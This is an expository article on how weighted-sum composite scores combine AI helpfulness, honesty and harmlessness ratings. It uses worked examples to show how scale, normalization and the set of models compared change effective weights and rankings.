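# Scale normalization and effective weights in combined AI safety and helpfulness scores

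## How a weighted sum combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

A composite score combines scores on several criteria into a single number. Researchers use composite scores to judge AI language models on qualities that no single test captures, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the simplest kind, a weighted sum, the evaluator scores a model on each criterion, multiplies each score by a number called its weight, and adds the results. A criterion's influence on the total depends on its weight, but also on how widely its scores vary, how the evaluator rescaled them, and how they correlate with scores on the other criteria. Readers tend to judge how much each criterion counts by its weight alone, and they can be badly wrong as a result.

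### The three criteria

The standard definitions come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that calls an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task, stays concise, and asks for details it lacks. An honest system is truthful about its own abilities and gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. A harmless system avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care where its advice could have serious consequences.

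*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks the helpful, honest and harmless framework among the most prominent and influential ones for AI assistants, though it calls the definitions loose. Askell and colleagues had already described the criteria as subtle and ambiguous, and they expected the best behavior to be a compromise. When a user wants help with something harmful, for example, being helpful to that user conflicts with being harmless to everyone else. The criteria also overlap. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* argues that honesty matters in a chatbot largely because it makes the system more helpful and prevents serious harms. Anyone who combines the three qualities into one number therefore has to decide how much of one makes up for a shortfall in another.

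### Turning behavior into numbers

Evaluators can't measure a model's helpfulness directly, so they use something they can count, such as benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions with known answers that a model gets right. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used tests of world knowledge as a proxy for honesty, tests of instruction following for helpfulness, and safety tests for harmlessness. They concede that honesty involves more than knowing facts, but a model has to know the truth in order to tell it.

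Another is the share of prompts that a model handles safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of its model Claude Fable 5.1, gives a "harmless response rate", the percentage of harmful requests where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. The requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages.

*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as percentages but calculates each differently. Helpfulness is a win rate, the percentage of test prompts on which a model's answer won a comparison. Harmlessness is the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. Honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This product only approximates the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If 80% of answers are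 truthful and 60% are informative, the formula gives 48%, but the actual share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) rates harmlessness on a scale from −2 to 2. A blunt refusal of a dangerous request gets 0, and a refusal that explains the risks and suggests something safer gets 2. Adding 2 to every rating would shift the scale to 0 to 4 without changing the differences between responses. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests advice to people whose options are closed off by war, poverty or legal status. It uses ratings from 1 to 5, given by an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs.

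Some evaluators turn ratings back into percentages by counting the responses that pass a threshold. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a scoring model whose scores typically fell between −10 and +3. The researchers counted a response as harmless if it scored −3 or more and as helpful if it scored above −2, thresholds they chose after looking through samples. Responses scoring −3.1 and −10 therefore count as equally harmful.

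The scores also have to run in the same direction. Kashyap and colleagues report a "safety score" that counts unsafe outputs, so lower is safer, and *Pak3H* (2026), an Urdu benchmark, does the same. Anyone adding such a score to the others has to reverse its sign first.

### The weighted sum and its two uses

For a model with scores on *k* criteria, the composite is

*Y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

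where *x*₁ is the score on the first criterion, *w*₁ is its weight, and so on. Often the weights add up to 1, which makes *Y* a weighted average.

In HearsayBench, Iranmanesh and colleagues rank 15 models by a weighted sum of four ratings: how well the model inferred the user's situation, whether the user could act on the advice, whether the tone fitted, and whether the model was honest about what it did not know. The first two ratings have a weight of 3/8 each and the last two 1/8 each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.15, 3.63, 4.34 and 4.23, so its composite is (3 × 4.15 + 3 × 3.63 + 4.34 + 4.23) / 8, or 3.99.

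The benchmark also rates how safe the advice is to follow, but Iranmanesh and colleagues deliberately left that rating out of the composite because it does not track the other ratings. Leaving it out gives it a weight of zero. GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same safety average, 3.08 and 3.06, but their composites are 4.39 and 3.60, so a reader who saw only the composites could not tell that the two models were rated about equally safe.

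Kashyap and colleagues weight their three percentages equally. They add helpfulness and honesty, subtract the unsafe share, and divide by three. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses the same average. Subtracting the unsafe share ranks models exactly as adding the safe share would, because the two versions differ by a constant 33.3 points. However, the resulting scale is odd, since a perfect model would score 66.7 and one of the systems in their comparison scores −3.13. Missing data are a worse problem. One method in the table has an honesty score of 87.44 and no other score, and its "average" is 29.14, which is 87.44 divided by three. The average in effect counts the two missing scores as zero, which is the worst possible result for helpfulness and the best possible one for harmlessness.

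Statisticians who build indices of countries have argued for decades over whether to combine indicators into one score. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005) write in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, a European Commission manual, that a single number is easier to interpret than many separate ones and makes ranking easy. It can also hide a serious failing on one dimension. The manual quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe on "non-aggregators", who would stop once they have a good set of indicators because they regard weighting as arbitrary. Feuer and colleagues come close to that position for AI, proposing to call one model better aligned than another if it does better on all three criteria. Their rule needs no weights, but it can't rank two models that each do better on different criteria.

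A composite can be used to rank models or to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. The scoring procedure may be a preference model, which learns from people's choices between responses, as Askell and colleagues described, or it may be an AI rater. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes one prompt for scoring helpfulness and honesty together from 1 to 10, and another for scoring harmfulness from 1 to 10, with 10 the most harmful.

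A developer who wants to train on several such scores at once usually has to combine them into one reward, and a weighted sum is the obvious way to do it. The arithmetic is the same as on a leaderboard, except that it compares responses instead of finished models. When the sum is used as a reward, building it badly changes how the model behaves instead of just misinforming readers.

### Four models and two criteria

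The following invented example uses only two criteria to keep the arithmetic short. Both are scored as percentages, where higher is better, and each has a weight of 0.5.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 98 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 99 | 79.5 |
| C | 75 | 97 | 86 |
| D | 80 | 96 | 88 |

The composite ranks the models D, C, B, A, the same order as helpfulness. This nearly reverses the harmlessness order, which is B, A, C, D. Only A and B keep their relative order, because B scores higher than A on both criteria and so ranks ahead under any positive weights.

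A few statistics show what happened. The *mean* is the ordinary average, 66.25 for helpfulness and 97.5 for harmlessness. The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest: 30 points for helpfulness, 3 for harmlessness. The *standard deviation* measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. To get it, take each score's distance from the mean, square the distances, average the squares, and take the square root. The harmlessness scores lie 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points from their mean. The squares average 1.25, and the root of that is 1.1. For helpfulness the same steps give 11.9. (Statisticians working from a sample would divide by three instead of four, which raises both figures and leaves their ratio unchanged.)

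*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. When one set is plotted against the other, a correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie on a falling straight line. Here the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is −0.80, so the more helpful models tend to be less harmless.

A weight multiplies the differences between models, and the differences in helpfulness are about ten times as large as those in harmlessness. D is 30 points more helpful than A, which adds 15 points to its composite, and 2 points less harmless, which subtracts 1, so D finishes 14 points ahead. Harmlessness supplies between 48 and 49.5 points of every model's composite, more than helpfulness does, but it hardly affects which model comes first because every model gets nearly the same amount.

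Harmlessness cannot affect the order of these four models. The two closest in helpfulness, C and D, are 5 points apart, which is 2.5 points in the composite, while the full range of harmlessness scores can contribute at most 1.5. The ranking would therefore stay D, C, B, A however the four harmlessness scores were reassigned among the models. Across the four models, the composite has a correlation of 0.998 with helpfulness and −0.76 with harmlessness, even though both criteria have the same positive weight.

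Harmlessness scores do cluster this closely in practice. The five Claude models that Anthropic tested without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation) had harmless response rates between 94.67% and 97.09%. The four it tested on its consumer site ranged from 98.54% to 99.54%. The win rates in Kashyap and colleagues' table, by contrast, range from 6.8% to 90.3%. These are different models on different tests, and nobody has added these columns together, but an equal-weight sum of them would in effect rank models by helpfulness. The problem is smaller in HearsayBench's composite, where the four ratings have ranges between 2.3 and 3 points, so the published weights are a better guide to how much each rating affects the total.

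Equal weights are not necessarily a mistake in the example. If three points of harmlessness matter little next to thirty points of helpfulness, the composite has ranked the models correctly. But B fails on 1 harmful prompt in 100 and D on 4, and someone who runs a service for millions of people may care about that more than about any difference in helpfulness. We cannot tell from the standard deviations which judgment is right. They show only that the *nominal weight*, the 0.5 in the formula, differs from the *effective weight*, the influence that a criterion actually has on the composite by some stated measure. Nardo and colleagues observe that weights "commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator", but this leaves open what kind of importance a number in a sum can represent.

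## What a weight can mean

Specialists interpret weights in two main ways. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ on several criteria, use weights to set an *exchange rate*, the number of points on one criterion that make up for losing one point on another. Most people who build or read indices of countries and universities treat a weight as a statement of importance, and expect a heavily weighted criterion to strongly affect the results. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) described obtaining weights either by asking people directly how important each criterion is or by working them out from combinations of scores that people find equally good. Critics were already arguing that answers to the direct question don't reflect how far the options differ, and so can't serve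 as weights in a sum.

Whichever answer one prefers, a weight has no meaning until one knows the scale of the scores it multiplies.

### The same composite under different weights

Take a composite of two criteria, *Y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Multiply every score on the second criterion by a positive number *c*, and divide its weight by *c*. The new composite is

*w*₁*x*₁ + (*w*₂/*c*)(*cx*₂) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ = *Y*

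The *c* cancels, so every model's composite stays the same. Since *c* can be any positive number, the weight can be too, as long as the units change to match. Adding a constant to every score on a criterion also leaves the differences between models unchanged.

Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, gives an example from educational testing. An exam has 100 multiple-choice questions worth one point each and four written questions worth ten points each, and the examiner wants the multiple-choice part to supply 60% of a 150-point scale. If each part is scored by total points, the weights are 0.9 for multiple choice and 1.5 for the written part. If each part is scored by the average per question, the weights are 90 and 6. Both pairs give every student the same mark, but someone who looked only at the weights would conclude from the first pair that the written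 part counts for more, and from the second that multiple choice counts for fifteen times as much.

The same thing can happen to the four invented models of the previous section, where helpfulness ran from 50 to 80, harmlessness from 96 to 99, and each had a weight of 0.5. Rescaling each criterion so that the lowest of the four scores becomes 0 and the highest 100 multiplies differences in helpfulness by 3.33 and differences in harmlessness by 33.3. To keep the differences between composites the same, the weights have to fall to 0.15 and 0.015, which become 0.91 and 0.09 when scaled up to add to 1. The publisher of this leaderboard could therefore accurately describe the same ranking as "50% harmlessness" or "9% harmlessness".

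### Weights as exchange rates

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. In a weighted sum, losing one point on criterion 2 lowers the composite by *w*₂, so a model must gain *w*₂/*w*₁ points on criterion 1 to restore it. HearsayBench gives a weight of 3/8 to inferring the user's situation and 1/8 to tone, so a model that loses one point on inferring the situation must gain three on tone to keep the same composite.

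Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove the general version. For any smooth formula, the exchange rate between two criteria is approximately the ratio of the composite's slopes, where a slope is how fast the composite rises as one score rises and the others stay fixed. In a weighted sum, the slopes are the weights, so the exchange rate is the same at every level of every score. Munda and Nardo conclude that a weight in a sum can only be a trade-off ratio.

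Munda and Nardo give the example of a sustainability index in which 100 million euros of GDP makes up for a drop of one percentage point in protected species. If GDP is measured in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If GDP is measured in euros per head, the same trade-off in a country of one million people is 100 euros against one percentage point, and the ratio of the weights drops to 100. The ratio changes even though the value placed on species hasn't. Munda and Nardo therefore deny that the weights measure importance, which they see as a property of the thing itself that can't depend on the unit used to measure it.

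Multi-attribute value theory, the branch of decision analysis that deals with such sums, handles differing units by tying each weight to a stated range. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes how the analyst chooses a least and a most desirable level for each criterion, sets these at 0 and 100, and asks the people responsible for the decision how much moving from 0 to 100 on one criterion matters compared with the same move on another. Suppose an evaluator chooses 90% and 100% as the two levels for harmlessness, 0% and 100% for helpfulness, and judges the two moves equally valuable. The weights on the rescaled criteria are then 0.5 each, and one percentage point of harmlessness on the original scale is worth ten of helpfulness. This rate doesn't depend on the models' scores, so it is the same whether the models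 tested later are far apart or nearly identical. It would be wrong if the evaluator didn't actually value the two moves equally.

Some official advice seems to contradict this by making weights depend on how much the options differ. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), guidance for British civil servants, warns that weights "must not be derived from their relative importance alone" and gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyer, but if all the cars are about equally safe, its weight should be much lower than those of other criteria.

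The small difference in safety affects the weight only because the guidance puts 0 and 100 at the worst and best of the cars on offer. A negligible difference then fills the whole scale, and safety needs a small weight to keep that difference from counting too much. The Government Analysis Function calls this a local scale, as opposed to a global scale, whose limits do not depend on the options. On a global scale, the buyer could keep the weight on safety high, and the near-equal scores would hardly affect the choice. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) states the rule for local scales: other things being equal, the greater the range of outcomes on a criterion, the greater its weight should be. Adjusting the weight in this way keeps the exchange rate per original point the same.

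A weighted sum imposes conditions that an evaluator may not accept, including a constant exchange rate between the scores. The Government Analysis Function's guide describes a call system where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds about 50 points of value, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. It recommends converting such measurements into value before weighting them. Harmlessness percentages may need the same conversion, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of harmful responses, while a rise from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty.

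The other condition is that the rate at which people would trade one criterion for another must not depend on a third. People who feel that it does tend to answer "it depends" when asked for a trade-off, and the guide advises taking that answer seriously. It would be a reasonable answer about AI models, since how much harmlessness one would give up for more helpful-looking advice surely depends on whether the advice is honest.

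### Weights as importance

Index builders who read weights as importance base this on how weights are explained to the public. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that developers present weights, and users understand them, as judgments of each variable's importance. One common way to set weights is to give experts 100 tokens and ask them to put more on the more important variables, without mentioning an exchange rate between variables. Kovacic (2021), in *Step 5*, a set of European Commission training slides, lists both meanings, relative importance and trade-off, and adds that equal weights do not mean equal contributions to the composite.

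Paruolo and colleagues accept that the ratio of two weights is a rate of substitution. In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011) attribute this trade-off view to most practitioners, but they find it unclear what "importance" would then mean. They propose treating the published weight as a claim that anyone can check against the results. A variable with half the total weight but a correlation below 0.01 with the composite would clearly contradict that claim.

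Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a dean who scores faculty members on publications, teaching and administration, and gives each a weight of one third because all three are supposed to matter equally. Suppose the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7 while the other two have variances of 1. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for one ninth each, so a lecturer who relied on the equal weights and spent the year on teaching would have made a mistake. (The paper prints 1/63 for the two smaller shares, which must be a slip, since the three shares have to add up to 1 when the scores are uncorrelated.)

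Saltelli and colleagues also have a practical objection to relying on the exchange rate alone. The weights may allow a trade that no model can make, because scores on one criterion hardly vary. In the four-model example, equal weights allow a model to make up for 10 lost points of helpfulness with 10 points of harmlessness. But model D already scores 96 on harmlessness and can gain at most 4. A model that lost 10 points of harmlessness could plausibly make up for them with helpfulness. Although the rate is the same in both directions, in practice nearly all the trades will use helpfulness to make up for lost harmlessness.

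Munda and Nardo respond that anyone who wants weights to represent importance should stop adding scores. They recommend rules derived from the work of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century voting theorist. According to Saltelli and colleagues, such a rule begins by comparing the options two at a time and giving each criterion's entire weight to whichever option scores higher on it, regardless of the margin. The units have no effect because only the order of the scores matters.

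With the four models and equal weights, B beats A on both criteria and every other pair is an exact tie. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.51, the ranking becomes D, C, B, A, the order of helpfulness. If it falls to 0.49, the ranking becomes B, A, C, D, the order of harmlessness. With only two criteria, the one with more weight decides every pair on which they disagree. More criteria would allow less lopsided results, but the rule would still treat a one-point deficit in harmlessness the same as a fifty-point deficit. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that the rule may lose information about the strength of preferences. That seems a serious loss for safety scores, and AI evaluators mostly still add scores instead.

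### The variance share

Any usable measure of how much each criterion influences a weighted sum has to be based on differences between models. Counting the points each criterion supplies is not enough, because harmlessness supplies more than half of every composite in the example but has no effect on the order of the models.

Psychometricians have used one such measure since at least the late 1960s under the name "effective weight". It is called the *variance share* here because effective weight can be measured in other ways. It relies on the *covariance* of two sets of scores, which is the average, over all models, of a model's deviation from the mean on one set times its deviation from the mean on the other. Covariance is positive when the two sets rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The covariance of a set of scores with itself is its variance.

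The variance of the composite is therefore Cov(*Y*, *Y*). Replace the first *Y* by the weighted sum, and the covariance splits into one term per criterion:

Var(*Y*) = *w*₁Cov(*x*₁, *Y*) + *w*₂Cov(*x*₂, *Y*) + … + *w*ₖCov(*x*ₖ, *Y*)

Dividing by Var(*Y*) gives each criterion its share, and the shares add up to 1:

share of criterion *i* = *w*ᵢCov(*x*ᵢ, *Y*) / Var(*Y*)

With two criteria, expanding *Y* gives the first criterion a numerator of *w*₁²Var(*x*₁) + *w*₁*w*₂Cov(*x*₁, *x*₂). The second criterion's numerator contains the same covariance term. The total variance contains that term twice, so each criterion gets half of the total covariance contribution.

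Changing the units does not affect the share, because the *c* cancels here too. In Brennan's exam, the multiple-choice part has a 58% share of the differences in students' underlying ability, meaning the average each would get over all the questions that could have been set. This share is the same under all four sets of weights that Brennan considers, and it is close to the 60% of the scale that the examiner wanted. The written part contributes the other 42% of these differences but 68% of the random error that comes from having asked these questions and not others, because four written questions are a small sample. Scores on AI benchmarks mix real differences with random error, so a large share may partly reflect an unreliable test.

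For the four models, the variance of helpfulness is 142.19, that of harmlessness is 1.25, and their covariance is −10.63. With both weights at 0.5, every product of two weights is 0.25:

- Helpfulness: 0.25 × 142.19 + 0.25 × (−10.63) = 32.89
- Harmlessness: 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.25 × (−10.63) = −2.34

The composite's variance is the sum, 30.55, so helpfulness has a share of about 108% and harmlessness about −8%.

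### How a positive weight can give a negative share

The negative share means that, among these four models, those with higher harmlessness scores tend to have lower composites. It doesn't mean that the composite penalizes harmlessness, since raising a model's harmlessness score always raises its composite. Helpfulness alone would give the composites a variance of 35.55. Adding harmlessness reduces it to 30.55 because the models that score higher on helpfulness mostly score lower on harmlessness, which narrows their lead slightly.

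The same thing happens with household income. *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components* (Shorrocks, 1982) examines how much sources such as earnings, investment income and transfer payments contribute to total income inequality. Transfer payments raise the income of everyone who gets them, but where they go mainly to people who earn little, they reduce inequality, and their share of the variance can be negative.

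When two criteria are negatively correlated, a criterion's share is negative if its weighted standard deviation is smaller than the other's multiplied by the size of the correlation. Here, harmlessness has a negative share because its weighted standard deviation is 0.56, which is less than 4.75, the product of helpfulness's weighted standard deviation (5.96) and the size of the correlation (0.80).

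Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of the variance. They prefer the correlation ratio, which is never negative. It is the average proportion by which the composite's variance would fall if one could hold a criterion fixed, and for a straight-line relation it equals the squared correlation. Harmlessness has a correlation of −0.76 with the composite, so it would score a respectable 0.58, but that figure hides the composite's tendency to fall as harmlessness rises. Keeping the minus sign therefore seems more informative to me.

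Halving the covariance is also open to question. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Some training methods remove the correlations first and apply the weights to what is left. If harmlessness took the whole covariance in the example, its share would be −16%. If helpfulness took it all, harmlessness would have 1%. Under any of these conventions, harmlessness contributes little or nothing to the spread of the composites, but the −8% figure depends on splitting the covariance equally.

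Even a criterion with a low share can change the ranking. The following table shows how the four models fare as the weight on harmlessness grows.

| Weight on harmlessness ÷ weight on helpfulness | Ranking | Variance share of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, C, B, A | −8% |
| 6 | C, D, B, A | −31% |
| 8.5 | B, C, D, A | 0% |
| 10.7 | B, C, D, A | 50% |

At a ratio of 6, D has already lost first place because of harmlessness, yet harmlessness's variance share is further below zero than before. At 8.5, harmlessness has moved B into first place, but its share is exactly zero. Between 8.5 and 10.7, the share jumps to 50% while the ranking stays the same. The variance share describes how the composite's spread divides up under a given set of weights. Testing whether a criterion affects which model wins requires changing its weight or its scores and ranking the models again.

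### Which question each reading answers

Suppose all four models scored 97 on harmlessness. Its variance share would be zero whatever its weight, but the evaluator might still want to trade the two scores one point for one point. If a fifth model then scored 90 on helpfulness and 70 on harmlessness, its composite at equal weights would be 80, which would put it third, behind D and C. An evaluator who had dropped harmlessness because it seemed to have no effect would have ranked the fifth model first. Adding this model raises the variance share of harmlessness from zero to 12%, even though the weights are unchanged.

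Anyone deciding what the composite should reward therefore needs to know the exchange rate. This applies to a buyer choosing a model and even more to a developer choosing a training reward, since a response that gains more in weighted helpfulness than it loses in weighted harmlessness will get the higher reward. Variance shares aren't enough to judge whether that trade is acceptable.

Even a sound exchange rate can mislead. Suppose a company values a point of harmlessness and a point of helpfulness equally, and publishes the original ranking of the four models under the label "50% safety". D is the right choice for that company. But a school that sees the label may assume that safety decided half of the ranking and that the winner is fairly safe compared with the others, when D is the least harmless of the four. The school wants to know what influenced the results among these models, and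 for that question the variance share of −8% is a useful warning. The exchange rate answers it only for someone who also has the scores.

The publisher could try to make the label true by giving the two criteria equal variance shares. This requires the weight ratio of 10.7 in the last row of the table, where B ranks first. One point of harmlessness would then make up for 10.7 points of helpfulness, a rate that nobody chose and that depends entirely on how far apart these four models' scores are.

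## Min-max and z-score normalization, and dependence on the models compared

An evaluator can give two criteria equal variance shares without working out a weight ratio, by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation and then applying equal weights. Statisticians call this kind of rescaling *normalization*, and index builders usually do it before adding up their indicators, which come in different units. Normalization also sets the exchange rate between the criteria. That rate depends on the *comparison set*, the group of models whose scores the evaluator uses for the rescaling, so it can change whenever a model joins or leaves.

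### The two formulas

*Min-max normalization* turns the lowest score in the comparison set into 0 and the highest into 1:

*x*′ = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

*Z-score normalization* measures how many standard deviations (SD) a score lies above or below the mean of the comparison set:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / SD

The evaluator then multiplies the normalized score by the nominal weight *w*. One raw point therefore adds *w*/(max − min) to a min-max composite and *w*/SD to a z-score composite. The subtracted minimum or mean is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Each point on a criterion gets more weight when the models' scores on it are closer together.

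*Step 4 Normalisation* (Domínguez-Torreiro, 2023), a set of European Commission training slides, explains that min-max gives every criterion the same range and z-scores give every criterion the same variance, but neither equalizes both. Min-max doesn't always raise the influence of a criterion with a very small range more than z-scores do, although Nardo and colleagues write that it does. For the four invented models of the earlier sections, the ratio of the ranges is 10 (30 to 3) and the ratio of the standard deviations is 10.7 (11.9 to 1.1), so z-scores raise the influence of harmlessness slightly more.

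### A fifth model reverses the order

The next table shows the results of both methods, with weights of 0.5, for the four models and then with a fifth model, E, added. E scores 70 on helpfulness and only 60 on harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Min-max, four models | Min-max, five models | Z-score, four models | Z-score, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 98 | 0.33 | 0.49 | −0.46 | −0.52 |
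| B | 60 | 99 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| C | 75 | 97 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| D | 80 | 96 | 0.50 | 0.96 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| E | 70 | 60 | – | 0.33 | – | −0.86 |

Of the four models, D has the highest helpfulness and the lowest harmlessness, so min-max gives it scores of 1 and 0 and a composite of 0.50. B is a third of the way up the helpfulness range and at the top of the harmlessness range, so it ranks first with a composite of 0.67. On raw scores with the same equal weights, D came first and B third. The order changes because min-max makes one point of harmlessness worth 10 points of helpfulness. Z-scores rank the models in the same order as min-max, with one point of harmlessness worth 10.7 points of helpfulness.

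Adding E leaves the helpfulness range at 30 points but widens the harmlessness range from 3 points to 39. D's harmlessness score of 96, previously the minimum, is now 36/39 of the way up the range, so D's composite nearly doubles. One point of harmlessness is now worth 30/39, or 0.77, points of helpfulness. The order of D, C and B reverses, although their raw scores did not change. Z-scores also reverse the order, with one point of harmlessness worth 0.72 points of helpfulness.

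For example, B is 3 points more harmless than D but 20 points less helpful, so the two tie when a point of harmlessness is worth 6.7 points of helpfulness. B ranks higher at a rate of 10, and D at 0.77. E's harmlessness score was much lower than it needed to be to cause the change. Under min-max, any newcomer with the same helpfulness and a harmlessness score below 93 would have reversed all three.

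E is worse than both C and D on both criteria, so it can't rank first of the five under any positive weights, but adding it changes which of the other models does. Adding one very unsafe model also makes harmlessness count for less in every comparison between the others, which is awkward for anyone who cares about safety. A company that had entered D on this leaderboard could move it into first place by also entering E.

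On a larger leaderboard, a single outlier has less effect on z-scores but the same effect on min-max normalization. Suppose the leaderboard had 25 copies of each of the four original models. Adding E would still stretch the harmlessness range to 39 points, and the min-max rate would still fall to 0.77. The standard deviation of harmlessness would rise only to 3.9, because E would be one of 101 scores, and the z-score rate would fall from 10.7 to 3.1. That is still low enough to reverse the order of the top three models.

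### Dividing by the best score and averaging ranks

Some evaluators divide each score by the highest score on that criterion, which gives one raw point a weight of *w*/max. The four models' highest scores are 80 for helpfulness and 99 for harmlessness, so a point of harmlessness becomes worth 80/99, or 0.81, points of helpfulness, close to the one-for-one rate of the raw scores. Adding E doesn't change the other models' normalized scores because E doesn't have the highest score on either criterion.

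Another weakness of dividing by the best score is that the result depends on where zero falls on the scale. Nardo and colleagues give an example in which two countries are scored on temperature and humidity. One country's composite rises very slightly from one year to the next if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls if they are in Fahrenheit. AI ratings can have the same problem. On a harmlessness scale from −2 to 2, like the one in *Pragma-VL*, dividing by a top score of 2 makes each point worth half the criterion's weight. Adding 2 to every rating first makes the top score 4 and each point worth a quarter of the weight. Min-max and z-scores are the same with or without this shift.

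Another option is to rank the models on each criterion and average the ranks. Nardo and colleagues say this method is simple and unaffected by outliers, but loses all information about how far apart the scores are. If ranks run from 1 for the worst of the four models to 4 for the best, B averages 3, C and D average 2.5, and A averages 2. Ranking has no fixed exchange rate, because a gap of one point and a gap of fifteen can both be worth one place.

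Ranks also depend on which models are compared. E falls between B and C on helpfulness, which puts C and D one more place ahead of B and leaves all three tied. The outcome would be the same if E had scored 95 on harmlessness instead of 60, because only its position matters.

| Method | Helpfulness points per harmlessness point, four models | The same, five models | Ranking of four | Ranking of five |
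|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1 | 1 | D, C, B, A | D, C, B, A, E |
| Min-max | 10 | 0.77 | B, C, D, A | D, C, B, A, E |
| Z-score | 10.7 | 0.72 | B, C, D, A | D, C, B, A, E |
| Division by best score | 0.81 | 0.81 | D, C, B, A | D, C, B, A, E |
| Average rank | varies | varies | B, then C and D tied, A | B, C and D tied, A, E |

The choice among methods can matter on real leaderboards too. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) ranked embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. They combined five decision-analysis methods with three ways of setting weights, making 15 schemes, and found that only a small subset of models stayed strong across tasks, schemes and selections of datasets. The schemes differ in more than normalization, so the result doesn't isolate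 the effect of normalization. They also object to the usual practice of averaging raw scores because it assumes that a point on one metric is comparable to a point on another.

### Rank reversal in decision analysis

Decision analysts call it *rank reversal* when adding or removing an option changes the order of the others. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, trace the systematic study of it to Belton and Gear, who found it in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). In this method, people compare options in pairs, and the analyst converts their answers into scores. The original version makes the scores on each criterion add up to 1 across all the options, so a new option lowers the others' scores, by more on some criteria than on others. Belton and Gear showed that adding a plainly inferior option, or a near copy of an existing one, could change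 which of the original options came first.

Critics of the method appealed to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that the preference between two options should not depend on whether a third is available. A weighted sum of raw scores satisfies this principle because each model's composite depends only on that model's own scores. Min-max and z-score normalization violate it because they rescale each score using the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation, of the whole group.

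Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, derives how min-max normalization can reverse a ranking. When the comparison set changes, the difference between any two remaining options on a criterion is multiplied by that criterion's old range divided by its new range. In the example, this factor is 3/39 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness. The factor is always positive, so the order within a single criterion never changes. A weighted sum can reverse only if the factors differ between criteria, because equal factors would scale all the gaps between composites by the same amount.

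Edalatpanah then tested this on eight invented suppliers scored on five criteria. When each supplier was removed in turn, three of the eight removals reversed the order of at least one pair. Adding a ninth supplier that was worse than all the others on every criterion reversed three pairs. The scoring rule used in these tests is new and more complicated than a weighted sum. A plain weighted sum of the same data keeps its order when the ninth supplier is added, but removing the supplier with the lowest score on the fifth criterion moves another from second place to fourth among the seven that remain.

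Reversals also occur in examples that weren't built to produce them. In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) reproduced 27 worked examples from published decision-analysis methods, most of which do not use a plain weighted sum. In 26 of them, the winner kept its place when a losing option got worse. Cabral and colleagues also scored the options two at a time and tried to rebuild the full ranking from the pairs. The result failed to match the original ranking in 13 of the 27 examples. In four of those, the pairs formed a cycle, in which one option beats a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Cabral and colleagues attribute most of the other failures to scaling constants that the methods compute from every option present.

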